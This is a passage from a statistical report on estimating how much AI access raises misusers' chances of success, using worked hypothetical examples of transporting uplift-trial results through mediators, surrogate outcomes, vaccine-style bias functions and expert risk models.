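
In a hypothetical trial, 30% of people who reach the middle stage succeed, as do 2% of those who don't, with or without AI.

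| Hypothetical group | Reach the stage without AI | Reach the stage with AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 30% | 50% | 10.4% | 16% | 5.6 points |
| Likely misusers | 40% | 80% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 11.2 points |

For misusers with AI, the chance of success is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%. Reaching the stage raises anyone's chance of success by 28 percentage points. AI access raises the share who reach it by 20 points among testers and 40 points among misusers, so the uplift is twice as large for misusers.

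The estimate can be fairly precise if researchers assume that AI affects success only by changing whether a person reaches the middle stage. Suppose the trial had 100 testers in each arm, and the researchers knew exactly how often misusers would reach that stage. If they estimate success rates separately for each arm, the 11.2-point estimate has a standard error of about 6 points. The assumption lets them pool the arms, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points. The testers' own uplift has a standard error of about 5 points. The pooled estimate would be biased if AI also helped people after the middle stage.

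### Treating the mediator as a fixed trait

It is wrong to reweight by the mediator M in the same way as by traits. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with the example of a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease.

Suppose a review of past cases finds that 60% of misusers reached the middle stage. The analyst weights the testers so that 60% of each arm has reached it. The success rate with AI is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2%, or 18.8%. The rate without AI is also 18.8%, so the estimated uplift is zero.

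The estimated uplift would be zero whatever share the review had found, because AI helps people in this example only by getting more of them to the stage, and the analyst has made the same share reach it in both arms. If AI also helped people after the stage, this method would capture some of that help but miss the rest of the uplift.

### When skill affects both progress and success

The most likely reason for the mediator formula to fail is a hidden trait that affects both M and Y. In another hypothetical trial, nobody succeeds without reaching the middle stage, and skilled people are more likely both to reach it and to succeed once they do.

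| Hypothetical people | Reach the stage without AI | Reach the stage with AI | Succeed after reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| High-skill | 60% | 90% | 50% |

As in earlier examples, 20% of testers and 60% of likely misusers are highly skilled, but here nobody has measured skill. With AI access, half of the testers reach the stage, and 24.4% of those who reach it succeed. Suppose the researchers learn that 70% of misusers would reach it with AI. The formula then estimates the misusers' success rate as 0.70 × 24.4%, or 17.1%, but the true rate is 28.6%.

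The formula fails because reaching the same stage doesn't make testers and misusers equally skilled. Among those who reach it with AI, 36% of testers and 77% of misusers are highly skilled. About 41% of the misusers who get that far would go on to succeed. In the selection diagram, S points to skill (Z), and Z points to both M and Y. Holding M fixed leaves the path S → Z → Y open, so M is not S-admissible.

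The result is worse still for uplift:

| Hypothetical result | Testers | Misusers, reweighted by M | Misusers, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 6.8% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Success with AI | 12.2% | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| Uplift | 5.4 points | 3.5 points | 10.2 points |

Reweighting by M moves the uplift estimate in the wrong direction. Without AI, only a fifth of testers reach the stage, most of them highly skilled, and 34% of those who reach it succeed. With AI, many more low-skill testers reach the stage, so the success rate there falls to 24.4%. AI therefore appears to make people worse at the final part of the task, although it doesn't change the success rate there at any given skill level.

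Random assignment cannot prevent this because it balances skill between the two arms only at the start, and AI access then changes who reaches the stage. Epidemiologists call the problem mediator–outcome confounding.

Conditioning on M can also create an error when testers and misusers are equally skilled on average. Suppose 20% of misusers are highly skilled, the same as among testers, but better equipment allows every misuser with AI to reach the stage. Their true success rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. The formula gives 24.4%, because the testers who reached the stage were a more skilled group than testers in general, whereas the misusers who reach it are simply all misusers. The relevant path is:

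S → M ← Z → Y

Holding M fixed opens this path because two arrows meet at M. Leaving M out of the analysis doesn't help either, because equipment would then affect success along the open path S → M → Y.

### Conditioning on traits as well

The repair is to hold both skill and M fixed. If the two together are S-admissible, the formula becomes:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(z) Σm P(y | do(x), m, z) P*(m | do(x), z)

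The calculation now gives the correct success rate with AI for both groups. The rate is 0.6 × 0.9 × 50% + 0.4 × 0.4 × 10% = 28.6% for the more skilled misusers and 0.2 × 1 × 50% + 0.8 × 1 × 10% = 18% for the better-equipped misusers.

In the first case, the researchers could have reweighted by skill alone, because equally skilled people reach the stage equally often in both populations. They need M in the second case because equipment lets misusers progress further than equally skilled testers do.

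This repair makes the mediator less attractive because researchers have to measure every trait that affects both progress and later success, if the trait also differs between the populations or influences who reaches the stage. They also need to know how often misusers at each skill level would reach it. If they have only a proxy for skill, some confounding will remain. They can still ignore differences that act only through M, such as equipment in this example.

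### Learning how misusers' progress responds to AI

Researchers can't randomly assign AI access to misusers, so they would usually have to estimate P*(m | do(x)) from records. Those records might contain P*(m | x), the share of misusers who reached the stage, calculated separately for those who chose to use AI and those who didn't. Pearl and Bareinboim show that P*(m | x) can replace P*(m | do(x)) if nothing affects both the choice to use AI and progress to the stage. The replacement still works if a hidden trait affects both the choice and final success, as long as that trait doesn't affect progress to the stage.

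That would often be doubtful. In the skill example, suppose 80% of high-skill misusers and 20% of low-skill misusers choose to use AI. About 83% of the misusers who use AI would reach the stage, compared with 24% of those who don't. The gap is 59 percentage points, but AI access raises the share by only 30 points. Researchers who knew each misuser's skill could get the right answer by comparing AI users with non-users separately at each skill level.

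For the same reason, comparing AI users in the two populations can be misleading. If misusers with AI reach the stage more often than testers with AI, it may be because misusers respond to AI differently, or because the misusers who choose to use AI are more capable.

Researchers can sometimes avoid needing to know who used AI. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorem can apply repeatedly, so that one mediator helps to transport the effect on another. Suppose AI access helps people obtain usable answers, A, and these answers help them reach the middle stage:

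X → A → M → Y

Suppose also that the populations differ only in how well they turn answers into progress. The formula is then:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σm P(y | do(x), m) Σa P(a | do(x)) P*(m | a)

The trial supplies everything except P*(m | a), the share of misusers who reach the stage with and without usable answers. In the first example, suppose 90% of people get usable answers with AI and 40% get them without it. Among misusers, 88% of those with usable answers reach the stage, compared with 8% of those without. AI access then raises the share of misusers who reach the stage from 40% to 80%, and the transported uplift is again 11.2 points.

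This would make older cases useful, because investigators might know that someone had good instructions, wherever they came from, and how far that person got. But the formula assumes that testers and misusers with the same access get usable answers equally often, that AI affects progress only through those answers, and that no hidden trait affects both answers and progress. Skilled people probably ask better questions and make better use of the replies, so researchers would still need to account for skill.

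### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers may also want to know how much of the uplift among misusers comes through the mediator, M. This part is called the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. For example, a safeguard that blocked help with the early stages of a task might remove the indirect effect and leave the direct effect.

Suppose AI access also helps people after the middle stage, so that 40% of those who reach it succeed with AI, compared with 30% without. Otherwise the figures are those of the first example. For misusers, three calculations separate the effects:

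- with AI, and reaching the stage as often as people with AI: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2% = 32.4%
- with AI, but reaching the stage only as often as people without AI: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 2% = 17.2%
- without AI, and reaching the stage as often as people without AI: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2% = 13.2%

The indirect effect is 32.4 − 17.2, or 15.2 points. The direct effect is 17.2 − 13.2, or 4 points.

The middle calculation describes somebody who has AI access but progresses as if they didn't, which never happens in practice. *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations* (Rudolph, Levy and van der Laan, 2019) defines this case using a random draw. Each person receives the treatment, and the analyst replaces their mediator value with one drawn from similar untreated people in the target population. The resulting direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the ordinary uplift,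 because the draw breaks the link between a person's own progress and other things that happen to them.

This definition is useful when AI access changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Hours of work are a likely example, because AI access might keep people working longer, and longer hours might help them both reach the middle stage and finish afterwards. If analysts ignore hours, mediator–outcome confounding remains. If they treat hours as a fixed trait, they compare only people who worked equally long and leave out the benefit of AI keeping people working longer. Analysts generally can't estimate direct and indirect effects under older definitions in this situation, because they would need to know how a person's hours with AI relate to the same person's progress without it.

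Rudolph, Levy and van der Laan's method could handle only one two-valued mediator. *Efficiently transporting causal (in)direct effects to new populations under intermediate confounding* (Rudolph and Díaz, 2021) extended it to several mediators with many possible values. *Nonparametric estimators of interventional (transported) direct and indirect effects* (Rudolph, 2022) then allowed several confounders affected by treatment and separated the contributions of different mediators.

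In this report's notation, with L for hours, Rudolph and Díaz compute the middle quantity as:

Σz,l,m P(y | x₁, l, m, z) P*(l | x₁, z) P*(m | x₀, z) P*(z)

Here x₁ means with AI and x₀ means without it. Hours follow their distribution among misusers with AI, and progress follows its distribution among misusers without AI. Only the first term comes from the trial. Applying it to misusers assumes a common outcome model, in which people with the same access, hours, progress and traits have the same average outcome in both populations. Researchers can test this assumption if they observe outcomes in the target population, but then they have less need to transport the estimate. The formula also requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

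If the researchers want only the total uplift, they can avoid this separation and treat hours and progress as a combined mediator in Pearl and Bareinboim's formula.

### The housing experiment

Rudolph and Díaz tried their method on the Moving to Opportunity trial, the housing voucher experiment introduced earlier. Whether a family used a voucher to move was the confounder affected by treatment. The mediators were eight measures of schooling, including school rankings, student-teacher ratios and the number of schools a child attended. The outcome was behavioural problems in adolescence, 10 to 15 years after the trial began.

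Through its effect on schooling, the voucher reduced behavioural problems among girls in Los Angeles and New York but increased them among girls in Chicago. Rudolph and Díaz used outcomes from about 1,000 girls in the first two cities to predict this indirect effect for about 600 girls in Chicago.

| Indirect effect through schooling, girls in Chicago | Estimate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
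|---|---|---|
| Transported, one-step estimator | 0.4 | −1.5 to 2.4 |
| Transported, targeted estimator | 1.5 | −1.5 to 4.2 |
| Observed in Chicago | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 |

The two transported estimates come from different statistical methods applied to the same data. Rudolph and Díaz consider them similar to the observed result. Both have the same sign as that result, although they were made without outcomes from Chicago, which is encouraging because the effect in the other cities had the opposite sign. But both intervals include zero and some protective effects, so the test could not have distinguished a successful prediction from a prediction of no effect.

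The researchers also had far more information about Chicago than anybody has about misusers. Chicago was part of the trial, so they knew which families had been randomly offered vouchers, which had moved and what schools the girls then attended. The only data they set aside were the outcomes. Even so, they describe the common outcome model as arguably their weakest assumption, since the local economy, the housing market or segregation could affect behaviour in one city and not another. Equipment, helpers and fear of arrest could likewise affect misusers differently from testers.

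In their simulations with 1,000 people and every statistical model correct, the 95% intervals contained the true indirect effect only about 90% of the time. With 10,000 people but a model that ignored how treatment changes the intermediate variable, the intervals for the direct effect contained the true value in 2.5% of runs for one estimator and 56% for the other. The biology and cyber trials described earlier had only about 150 participants each.

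Several trials together could at least show where populations differ. *Privacy-Preserving Causal Meta-Mediation Analysis with Survival Outcomes* (Beclin and Vo, 2026) estimates the treatment's effect on the mediator from one site and the mediator's relationship with the outcome from another. It repeats this for every pair of sites, adjusting each estimate to the target population's recorded traits.

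Suppose AI access raises the share of people reaching the middle stage by 20 percentage points in one uplift trial and 40 in another, while reaching it adds 28 points to the success rate in both. The estimated uplift will be 5.6 or 11.2 points, depending only on which trial supplies the effect on progress. If the estimate changed with the trial that supplied the success rates, researchers would have reason to doubt that the stage means the same thing in different groups. Beclin and Vo assume that treatment doesn't affect any mediator–outcome confounder, so the calculation could be invalid if AI access changes how many hours people work and those hours affect both their progress and their success. Even if two trials of students agreed, misusers might not resemble either group.

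### When data on the mediator are missing

If nobody knows how often misusers reach the stage, researchers can try a range of values. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for medical trials in which the study changes how many people take their treatment. Trials may pay participants and give them more contact with staff, so patients in ordinary care may be less likely to start or continue a drug. Most analysts ignore this difference, and so in effect assume that patients elsewhere would behave like trial participants.

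Ross and colleagues represent adherence in the target population by multiplying the trial's adherence rate by a number, δ, which can differ between treatments. In their example, a trial of two medications for opioid addiction, 72% of patients assigned to extended-release naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine-naloxone started their medication. In another trial, the figures were 47% and 73%. These are about 0.65 and 0.78 times the first trial's rates, so a single δ for both drugs would have been wrong.

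The same method can apply to progress in a misuse trial. In the first hypothetical example, where 50% of testers reach the middle stage with AI and 30% without it:

uplift = 28 × (0.5 δ₁ − 0.3 δ₀) points

Here δ₁ is the ratio of misusers' progress to testers' progress with AI, and δ₀ is the ratio without it. Ross and colleagues usually expect δ to be below 1, because trials encourage adherence. For misusers it could be above 1 if they have more time than testers. If both ratios lie between 1 and 1.6, the uplift could be anywhere from 0.6 to 14 points. If they are also equal, it lies between 5.6 and 9 points. The correct answer in the example, 11.2 points, falls outside that narrower range because δ₁ is 1.6 and δ₀ is 1.33.

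The method therefore depends on what researchers believe about misusers with and without AI. Ross and colleagues also suggest giving some values of δ more probability than others and drawing from them repeatedly to produce a spread of estimates. But the method assumes that the trial conditions affect the outcome only through the mediator, so no range of δ can account for misusers who are better at finishing the task.

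Partial records raise a different problem, because investigators are more likely to notice misusers who get far. Suppose they learn about 75% of misusers who reach the middle stage but only 25% of those who don't. If 80% of misusers with AI and 40% of those without it actually reach the stage, the figures among known cases would be 92% and 67%. The transported uplift would then be 7.2 points instead of the correct 11.2. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the two detection rates, but to find those rates they would have to estimate how many attempts nobody noticed.

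Mhasawade and Chunara (2024), in *Disparate Effect of Missing Mediators on Transportability of Causal Effects*, studied how sensitive an estimated indirect effect is to missing mediator data. They measured the severity of the problem as the share of variation in the correct weights that the available data fail to capture. In their simulation, when that share was 0.1, the estimated effect in the group with missing data was 2.72, with a 95% interval from 2.62 to 2.81. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the share exceeded 0.29, and at 0.9 the interval ran from −5.20 to 6.51. The 0.29 threshold applies to their simulated population, so it doesn't show how many missing cases would be acceptable in a misuse study. Their method also requires researchers to know why the data are missing.

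### Possible mediators in misuse studies

Uplift trials already record some possible mediators, such as the steps people complete and the attempts they make, but the same information is harder to find for misusers.

| Possible mediator | Where data on misusers might come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers obtained | Conversation logs held by AI companies | Logs leave out other services and people who don't use AI |
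| Hours persisted | Account activity, seized devices, court records | Much of the work may happen offline |
| Stage reached | Incident reports, prosecutions | Early failures may go unnoticed, and an arrest cuts an attempt short |

Time spent getting round a system's safeguards is another candidate, mainly for studies of misuse rates.

Getting usable answers is an early step, so AI access may affect it fairly similarly in testers and misusers. But skill, equipment and money could all affect whether people go on to succeed. Testers and misusers have less room to differ after a late stage, but predicting how often misusers would reach that stage is almost as hard as predicting how often they would succeed. Few testers may reach it, which would make estimates of their success rate from there very imprecise. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, only nine people completed the core tasks.

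How many hours people keep working may depend on whether AI is helping them, so hours don't measure persistence as a trait. Hours also create an overlap problem, because the laboratory trial offered each participant only 156 hours, and no reweighting of its results can show how often people succeed after 1,000 hours.

All three mediators also require a comparison between misusers with and without AI. A company's logs might help researchers estimate misusers' success rate with its system, but not their uplift, because the logs contain nobody without access. Researchers could use cases from before capable chatbots existed to estimate the success rate without AI, but they would have to assume that misusers' skills, the available tools and the chance of detection had stayed much the same, or adjust for the changes.

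## Can a milestone or benchmark score stand in for the harm itself?

In the calculations so far, the trial recorded the outcome that researchers wanted to transport, such as finishing a laboratory task. But decisions about AI systems concern real attacks, which no trial can let its participants carry out. Every trial therefore measures a surrogate outcome, something earlier or safer than an attack. To estimate harm from the surrogate, researchers need to know how the two are related, and the trial contains no data on that.

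It is easy to confuse a surrogate with the other stand-ins.

| Stand-in | What the trial records | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for a trait | The proxy and the final outcome | How common each value of the proxy is among misusers |
| Mediator used for reweighting | The mediator and the final outcome | How often misusers would reach it with and without AI |
| Surrogate outcome | The surrogate only | How the surrogate relates to the final outcome |

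The middle stage of a task is a mediator if the trial continues to the end of the task, and a surrogate if the trial stops at that stage. Below, M is the surrogate and Y is the final outcome.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have long used surrogates because, as Prentice (1989) notes, measuring the true endpoint can be invasive, uncomfortable or expensive. His criterion for a valid surrogate requires that, once we know its value, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

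P(y | x, m) = P(y | m)

The treatment must also affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. In a misuse trial, people who reached the middle stage would have to succeed equally often with and without AI access.

A strong correlation between M and Y doesn't guarantee this. The criterion fails if AI also helps or hinders people after the stage. It can fail even if AI does neither, as in the earlier hypothetical trial with unmeasured skill. In that trial, people with AI succeeded less often after reaching the stage because AI had brought less skilled people that far.

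To check the criterion, researchers have to observe Y in both arms of a trial. They can do this when Y is the last step of a harmless task, but not when Y is an attack.

### The surrogate index

Suppose a trial shows how AI access changes M, and separate records show M and Y for other people. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues combine the two using a surrogate index, which is the predicted outcome for somebody with a given surrogate value and given traits:

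g(m, z) = P(Y = 1 | m, z), estimated from the records

uplift = Σz P(z) Σm g(m, z) [P(m | do(x₁), z) − P(m | do(x₀), z)]

Uplift can be estimated without any tester attempting the second half of the task. Suppose AI access raises the share of testers who reach the middle stage from 30% to 50%, and the records show success rates of 30% for attempts that reached that stage and 2% for those that didn't. The estimated uplift is then 0.2 × 28, or 5.6 percentage points.

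Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap*, compare this method with their own and list its main assumptions:

1. Among trial participants with the same traits, who received the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared.
2. Among people with the same surrogate value and traits, the outcome is independent of the treatment (surrogacy).
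3. People with the same surrogate value and traits have the same outcomes, on average, in the records and in the trial (comparability).

The records must also include people with every relevant combination of surrogate value and traits. The second assumption is Prentice's criterion applied among people with the same traits.

Athey's method doesn't require knowing who in the records received the treatment, so it would suit misuse cases in which investigators know how far somebody got but not whether a chatbot helped. Gilbert and colleagues, working on vaccines, independently developed nearly the same method, but theirs assumes that nobody in the records received the treatment, which would suit attempts made before capable chatbots existed. The two methods give the same answer if surrogacy and comparability hold, but their errors can differ if either assumption fails.

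M can also combine several measurements, such as the stage reached, the materials obtained and the number of mistakes found. This makes surrogacy more plausible, because there are fewer ways for AI to affect success without changing M. But each added measurement must also appear in the records, and old case files are unlikely to list the mistakes someone found.

### Records that show who used AI

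If the records do show who used AI, researchers can relax the surrogacy assumption. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, consider an experiment that measured only M, together with observational data on X, M and Y from the same population. In their simplest case:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(y | x, m) P(m | do(x))

The first term comes from the records and the second from the experiment. The first term still contains x, so AI may affect success after the stage as well as before it. For example, if the records show that 40% of AI users and 30% of others succeed after reaching the stage, and 2% succeed otherwise, the success rates are 21% and 10.4%, an uplift of 10.6 points.

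The formula also works if a hidden trait affects both the choice to use AI and progress to the stage, because the experiment removes that bias. It can fail if a hidden trait also affects final success.

For more complicated diagrams, Tikka and Karvanen turn the problem into one of transport by treating each experiment as if it took place in a separate population. They draw S nodes pointing mainly at the variables that the treatment could affect but the experiment didn't measure. These S nodes mark missing information, whereas those in an ordinary selection diagram mark possible differences between people. They then run a modified version of an existing transport algorithm. They prove that if the algorithm finds a formula, removing the labels of the imaginary populations gives a valid formula for the original problem. If the algorithm finds none, a valid formula might still exist, because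 they prove that transportability is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

The theorem concerns a single real population. A misuse study would need further S nodes for the ways misusers differ from testers, and there could be no formula once those nodes are added.

### Surrogates in a different population

In *External Validity and Transportability* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim consider Prentice's definition of a surrogate inadequate because it doesn't mention changing conditions. They argue that a surrogate should predict outcomes and also robustly predict the treatment's effects when conditions change. They define M as a surrogate for Y if observing M in the target population lets researchers transport the treatment's effect on Y without measuring Y again, whatever mechanism caused M to vary.

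A quiz shows why the last condition matters. Suppose that, in a supervised trial, people pass a quiz if and only if they understand a task. AI access raises the share who understand it from 30% to 50%. Of those who understand the task, 30% succeed at it, compared with 2% of the rest, so 16% of the people with AI succeed. The quiz satisfies Prentice's criterion. Now suppose that people elsewhere take the quiz unsupervised, and 90% of those with AI pass because many copy its answers. The index predicts that 27.2% of them will succeed, but the correct figure is still 16%, because only half of them understand the task. The quiz was a good surrogate only while people had to understand the task to pass. A benchmark score can fail in the same way if a developer trains a system on questions resembling the test.

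Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, also prove a result that allows the link between surrogate and outcome to come from the target population itself:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σm P*(y | m) P*(m | do(x))

This requires that knowing X doesn't help predict Y once we know M, and that researchers can transport AI's effect on M. The mediator formula used testers' success rates after the stage. This one uses misusers' rates, so it allows for misusers being better than testers at finishing a task.

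Whether any real milestone meets these conditions depends on the causal diagram. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, complains that work using such diagrams relies on "toy" models and has few substantive empirical examples. He says the approach answers the causal question for anyone who can already say how the world works. That criticism applies strongly to misuse, because nobody can be confident of the diagram linking a milestone to an attack.

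### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even give the wrong sign of an effect. This could happen if AI helps people finish a written plan, but its plans contain errors that users don't notice.

| Hypothetical group | Finish a plan | Succeed with a finished plan | Succeed without one | Succeed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| With AI | 60% | 15% | 5% | 11% |

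AI access doubles the share of people who finish a plan, and people who finish a plan succeed more often than those who don't, with or without AI. Yet AI access lowers the overall success rate by 4.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A researcher who ended the trial at the planning stage and applied the success rates of people without AI to both groups would predict an uplift of 10.5 points.

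The paradox can also occur if AI has no effect after the milestone. In the next example, half the people are highly skilled, and nobody succeeds without reaching the milestone.

| Hypothetical people | Reach the milestone without AI | Reach the milestone with AI | Succeed after reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| High-skill | 80% | 60% | 50% |

AI access raises the share who reach the milestone from 45% to 65% but lowers the success rate from 20% to 15%. It helps people who could never have finished the task to reach the milestone, and distracts some who would have finished without AI.

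A short calculation shows what rules the paradox out. Let p be the share who reach the milestone, a the success rate among those who reach it and b the success rate among those who don't, with subscripts 1 for AI access and 0 for none. Then:

uplift = (p₁ − p₀)(a₀ − b₀) + p₁(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − p₁)(b₁ − b₀)

A surrogate index estimated from people without AI captures only the first term. In the plan example, that term is 10.5 points and the second is −15. The uplift cannot be negative if all of these conditions hold:

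- AI access doesn't reduce the share who reach the milestone.
- Without AI, people who reach it succeed at least as often as people who don't.
- People with AI succeed at least as often as people without it who got equally far.

The conditions can hold for everybody pooled together or within each group of similar people. A trial can check the first condition, and old records might support the second. The third is hard to check because that requires knowing the final outcome for people with AI. In the example with two skill levels, the third condition fails when everybody is pooled, since 44% of those who reach the milestone without AI succeed, compared with 23% of those who reach it with AI.

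Even when all three conditions hold, we can conclude only that AI doesn't reduce success. The true uplift could still be much smaller or larger than the index predicts. For misuse, the more dangerous mistake is probably to overlook help that comes after the milestone. For example, a trial that scores written plans wouldn't measure a system's help with troubleshooting.

### Computer tasks, laboratory steps and completion

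Existing trials suggest that the choice of surrogate makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues found a 3.4-fold gain on computer-based biology tasks, which is above the 95% interval for the effect on completion in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Using the first result to predict the second would probably have overestimated the effect.

That doesn't establish that computer tasks are bad surrogates in general, because the studies also differed in their participants, time limits, AI systems and scoring. Success meant a correct answer in one study and a completed chain of tasks in the other. A trial that gave the same people both kinds of task would separate these explanations better.

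When a project requires success at several steps, a trial that counts only finished projects can miss a real gain from AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 60% to 80% on each of four steps, while a fifth step depends on manual skill and has a 10% chance of success with or without AI. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing rises from 1.3% to 4.1%. That is a threefold increase, but with 75 people in each arm, researchers should expect only about one finisher without AI and three with it. A trial of that size could easily find no difference, or more finishers without AI.

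Comparing steps within the laboratory trial is cleaner, because the participants and AI systems are the same. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step but not in completing the core tasks, so a researcher who used an early step as the surrogate would have reported a more favourable result for AI than one who measured completion.

At least three things could explain this pattern. AI may have got weaker participants through the early steps, as in the skill example. It may have given poor advice later, as it often did in molecular cloning. Or participants who were ahead may have run out of time, in which case a patient misuser could still benefit from the lead. Much of the pattern could also be due to chance. The trial had too few completions to distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for misuse.

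### How vaccine researchers allow for an imperfect surrogate

Vaccine researchers have a similar problem with rare diseases. Group B Streptococcus causes invasive disease in about one to three of every 1,000 live-born infants, so a trial that counted cases would have to be very large. Developers instead plan to measure antibodies in umbilical cord blood. *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development* (Gilbert, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator could grant provisional approval based on antibody levels without assuming that they are a perfect surrogate.

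Their calculation has two steps. The first takes the relationship between antibodies and disease from unvaccinated people in an observational study to the placebo group of a trial. The second takes it from the placebo group to the vaccinated group. At each step, the analyst states how wrong the assumption might be, using a quantity called a bias function. Among people with the same traits and antibody level:

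u(transport) = disease rate in the observational study − disease rate in the placebo group

u(surrogate) = disease rate in the vaccinated group − disease rate in the placebo group

If both are constants, the estimated disease rates are:

without vaccine: average index − u(transport)

with vaccine: average index − u(transport) + u(surrogate)

The analyst repeats the calculation for every plausible pair of values and reports one interval that covers all the resulting confidence intervals. A regulator might approve the vaccine only if the whole interval lies above a minimum such as 30% efficacy.

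The analyst can choose a range for u(surrogate) by asking how much of the vaccine's effect works through antibodies. In the 2024 version, Gilbert and colleagues assume a disease rate of 5 per 1,000 and a vaccine that prevents 70% of cases, or 3.5 per 1,000. If at least half of that effect works through antibodies, the rest is at most 1.75 per 1,000, so they let u(surrogate) range from −1.75 to 1.75. For u(transport), they suggest checking how much disease rates vary between observational studies from different periods or regions.

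Allowing for an imperfect surrogate has a drawback, which Gilbert and colleagues measured by simulation. They simulated antibodies that were a perfect surrogate, then analysed the data with increasing allowance for imperfection. The table shows how often the simpler of their two estimators met the 30% standard.

| Share of the effect that the analyst assumes antibodies explain | Vaccine with 50% efficacy | Vaccine with 90% efficacy |
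|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 83% | 14% | 99% |
| 67% | 2% | 99% |

The allowance barely affects the excellent vaccine but makes the moderate one very unlikely to pass. Another simulation shows an overlap problem. With 90% efficacy, some vaccinated people had antibody levels outside the range in the observational study, and the more flexible estimator's intervals contained the true efficacy less often than they should have. AI access could likewise help novices get further than anyone so inexperienced did without it, and old records would then contain nobody comparable.

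An analyst who can't defend a range for u can instead find the tipping point, the value of u at which the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether an error that large is plausible.

### What a similar calculation for misuse would need

The same arithmetic works for misuse, but the cautious choice of limit is different. A vaccine regulator worries about overstating a benefit, and so looks at the lower limit of efficacy. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system would worry about understating harm, and so would look at the upper limit of uplift.

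In the surrogate index example, AI access raised the share reaching the middle stage from 30% to 50%, and the estimated uplift was 5.6 points. Suppose that people with AI who reach the stage could succeed up to 10 points more or less often than estimated from the records. Because half of the AI group reaches the stage, the uplift could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 10.6 points, before allowing for chance. If an uplift of 10 points would change the decision, the tipping point is (10 − 5.6) / 0.5, or 8.8 points of extra success among people with AI who reach the stage.

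With transport failure, the effect on the uplift depends on whether the error is the same at every stage. If the testers would succeed 2 points less often than the records imply at every stage, both success rates fall by 2 points and the uplift is unchanged. But if reaching the milestone adds only 14 points to their success rate instead of 28, the uplift halves to 2.8 points. Assuming a constant error is therefore a poor test of an uplift measured in percentage points, and the analyst should also vary how much reaching the milestone adds to the success rate.

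The calculation would need four kinds of evidence:

1. A trial of AI's effect on the milestone.
2. Records of people without AI that show both the milestone and the final outcome.
3. Limits on how far those records could mislead about the people in the trial, and on how much AI could help or hinder after the milestone.
4. A way to carry the result from testers to misusers.

The second is the hardest. In the vaccine simulations, the observational study had 39,000 participants and about 195 cases of disease. Serious attacks are far too rare to provide that much data, and unsuccessful attempts often leave no record. Gilbert and colleagues also recommend measuring the surrogate the same way and at the same time in both studies, but case files written for a prosecution won't match an uplift trial's measurement schedule.

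The fourth doesn't arise in the vaccine calculation, because Gilbert and colleagues estimate the effect in the trial's own population. But if AI access raised the share of misusers reaching the stage from 40% to 80%, as in an earlier example, the index would be 11.2 points instead of 5.6. That difference is larger than the whole allowance made above for surrogate failure.

A more practical version would replace harm with the completion of a safe task that resembles the whole project. Trials could then follow some participants to the end of the task, compare people with and without AI who had reached the same milestone, and use the result to set a range for u(surrogate). Researchers would still have to judge how well the result carries over from the safe task to an attack, because an attack also depends on intent, concealment and access to dangerous materials.

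### From benchmark scores to risk models

A benchmark is further from harm than a milestone because its score measures the AI system, not a person using it. On one test, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored well below the best system working alone. To learn how scores relate to uplift, researchers would need trials of several systems, and each system would contribute only one data point. Medical statisticians distinguish surrogates that predict outcomes for individuals from those where a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. A benchmark used to judge new systems has to be the second kind, and there are too few comparable uplift trials to check whether it is.

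Without such data, a risk modeller can ask experts to estimate how benchmark results relate to harm. A risk model might multiply the number of people who attempt an attack by their chance of passing each stage and by the harm if they succeed. The experts see a system's benchmark results and estimate how those chances would change. In effect, they are estimating the surrogate index, the bias functions and the difference between testers and misusers together. Other people can challenge the resulting numbers, but you can't tell from a single probability which of the three judgements an expert is unsure about.

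The wording of the questions put to experts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose half of the people attempting a task pass each of two stages 90% of the time, and the other half pass each 10% of the time. If an expert correctly says that the average person passes each stage 50% of the time, a modeller who multiplies the two figures gets 25%. The true share who pass both is 41%, because most of those who pass the first stage are from the more skilled half. The modeller should instead ask how many of those who pass the first stage will pass the second. Errors also multiply across stages, so if three estimates are each 1.5 times too high, their product is about 3.4 times too high.

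The laboratory trial is one check on expert judgement. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI access to more than double the completion rate, but it made no clear difference. They were predicting a trial result rather than translating a benchmark score, and a single trial is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, misuse should be harder to forecast than this trial, which had a harmless task, a fixed time limit and a known group of participants.

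The automated tests that Romero-Severson and colleagues propose would leave experts less to guess, because a score would refer to a specific obstacle in the laboratory. Each test would still need checking against new trials from time to time, because a later system might help people at a point where earlier ones did not.

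## How are misuse rates from red teams and behavioural experiments carried to real users?

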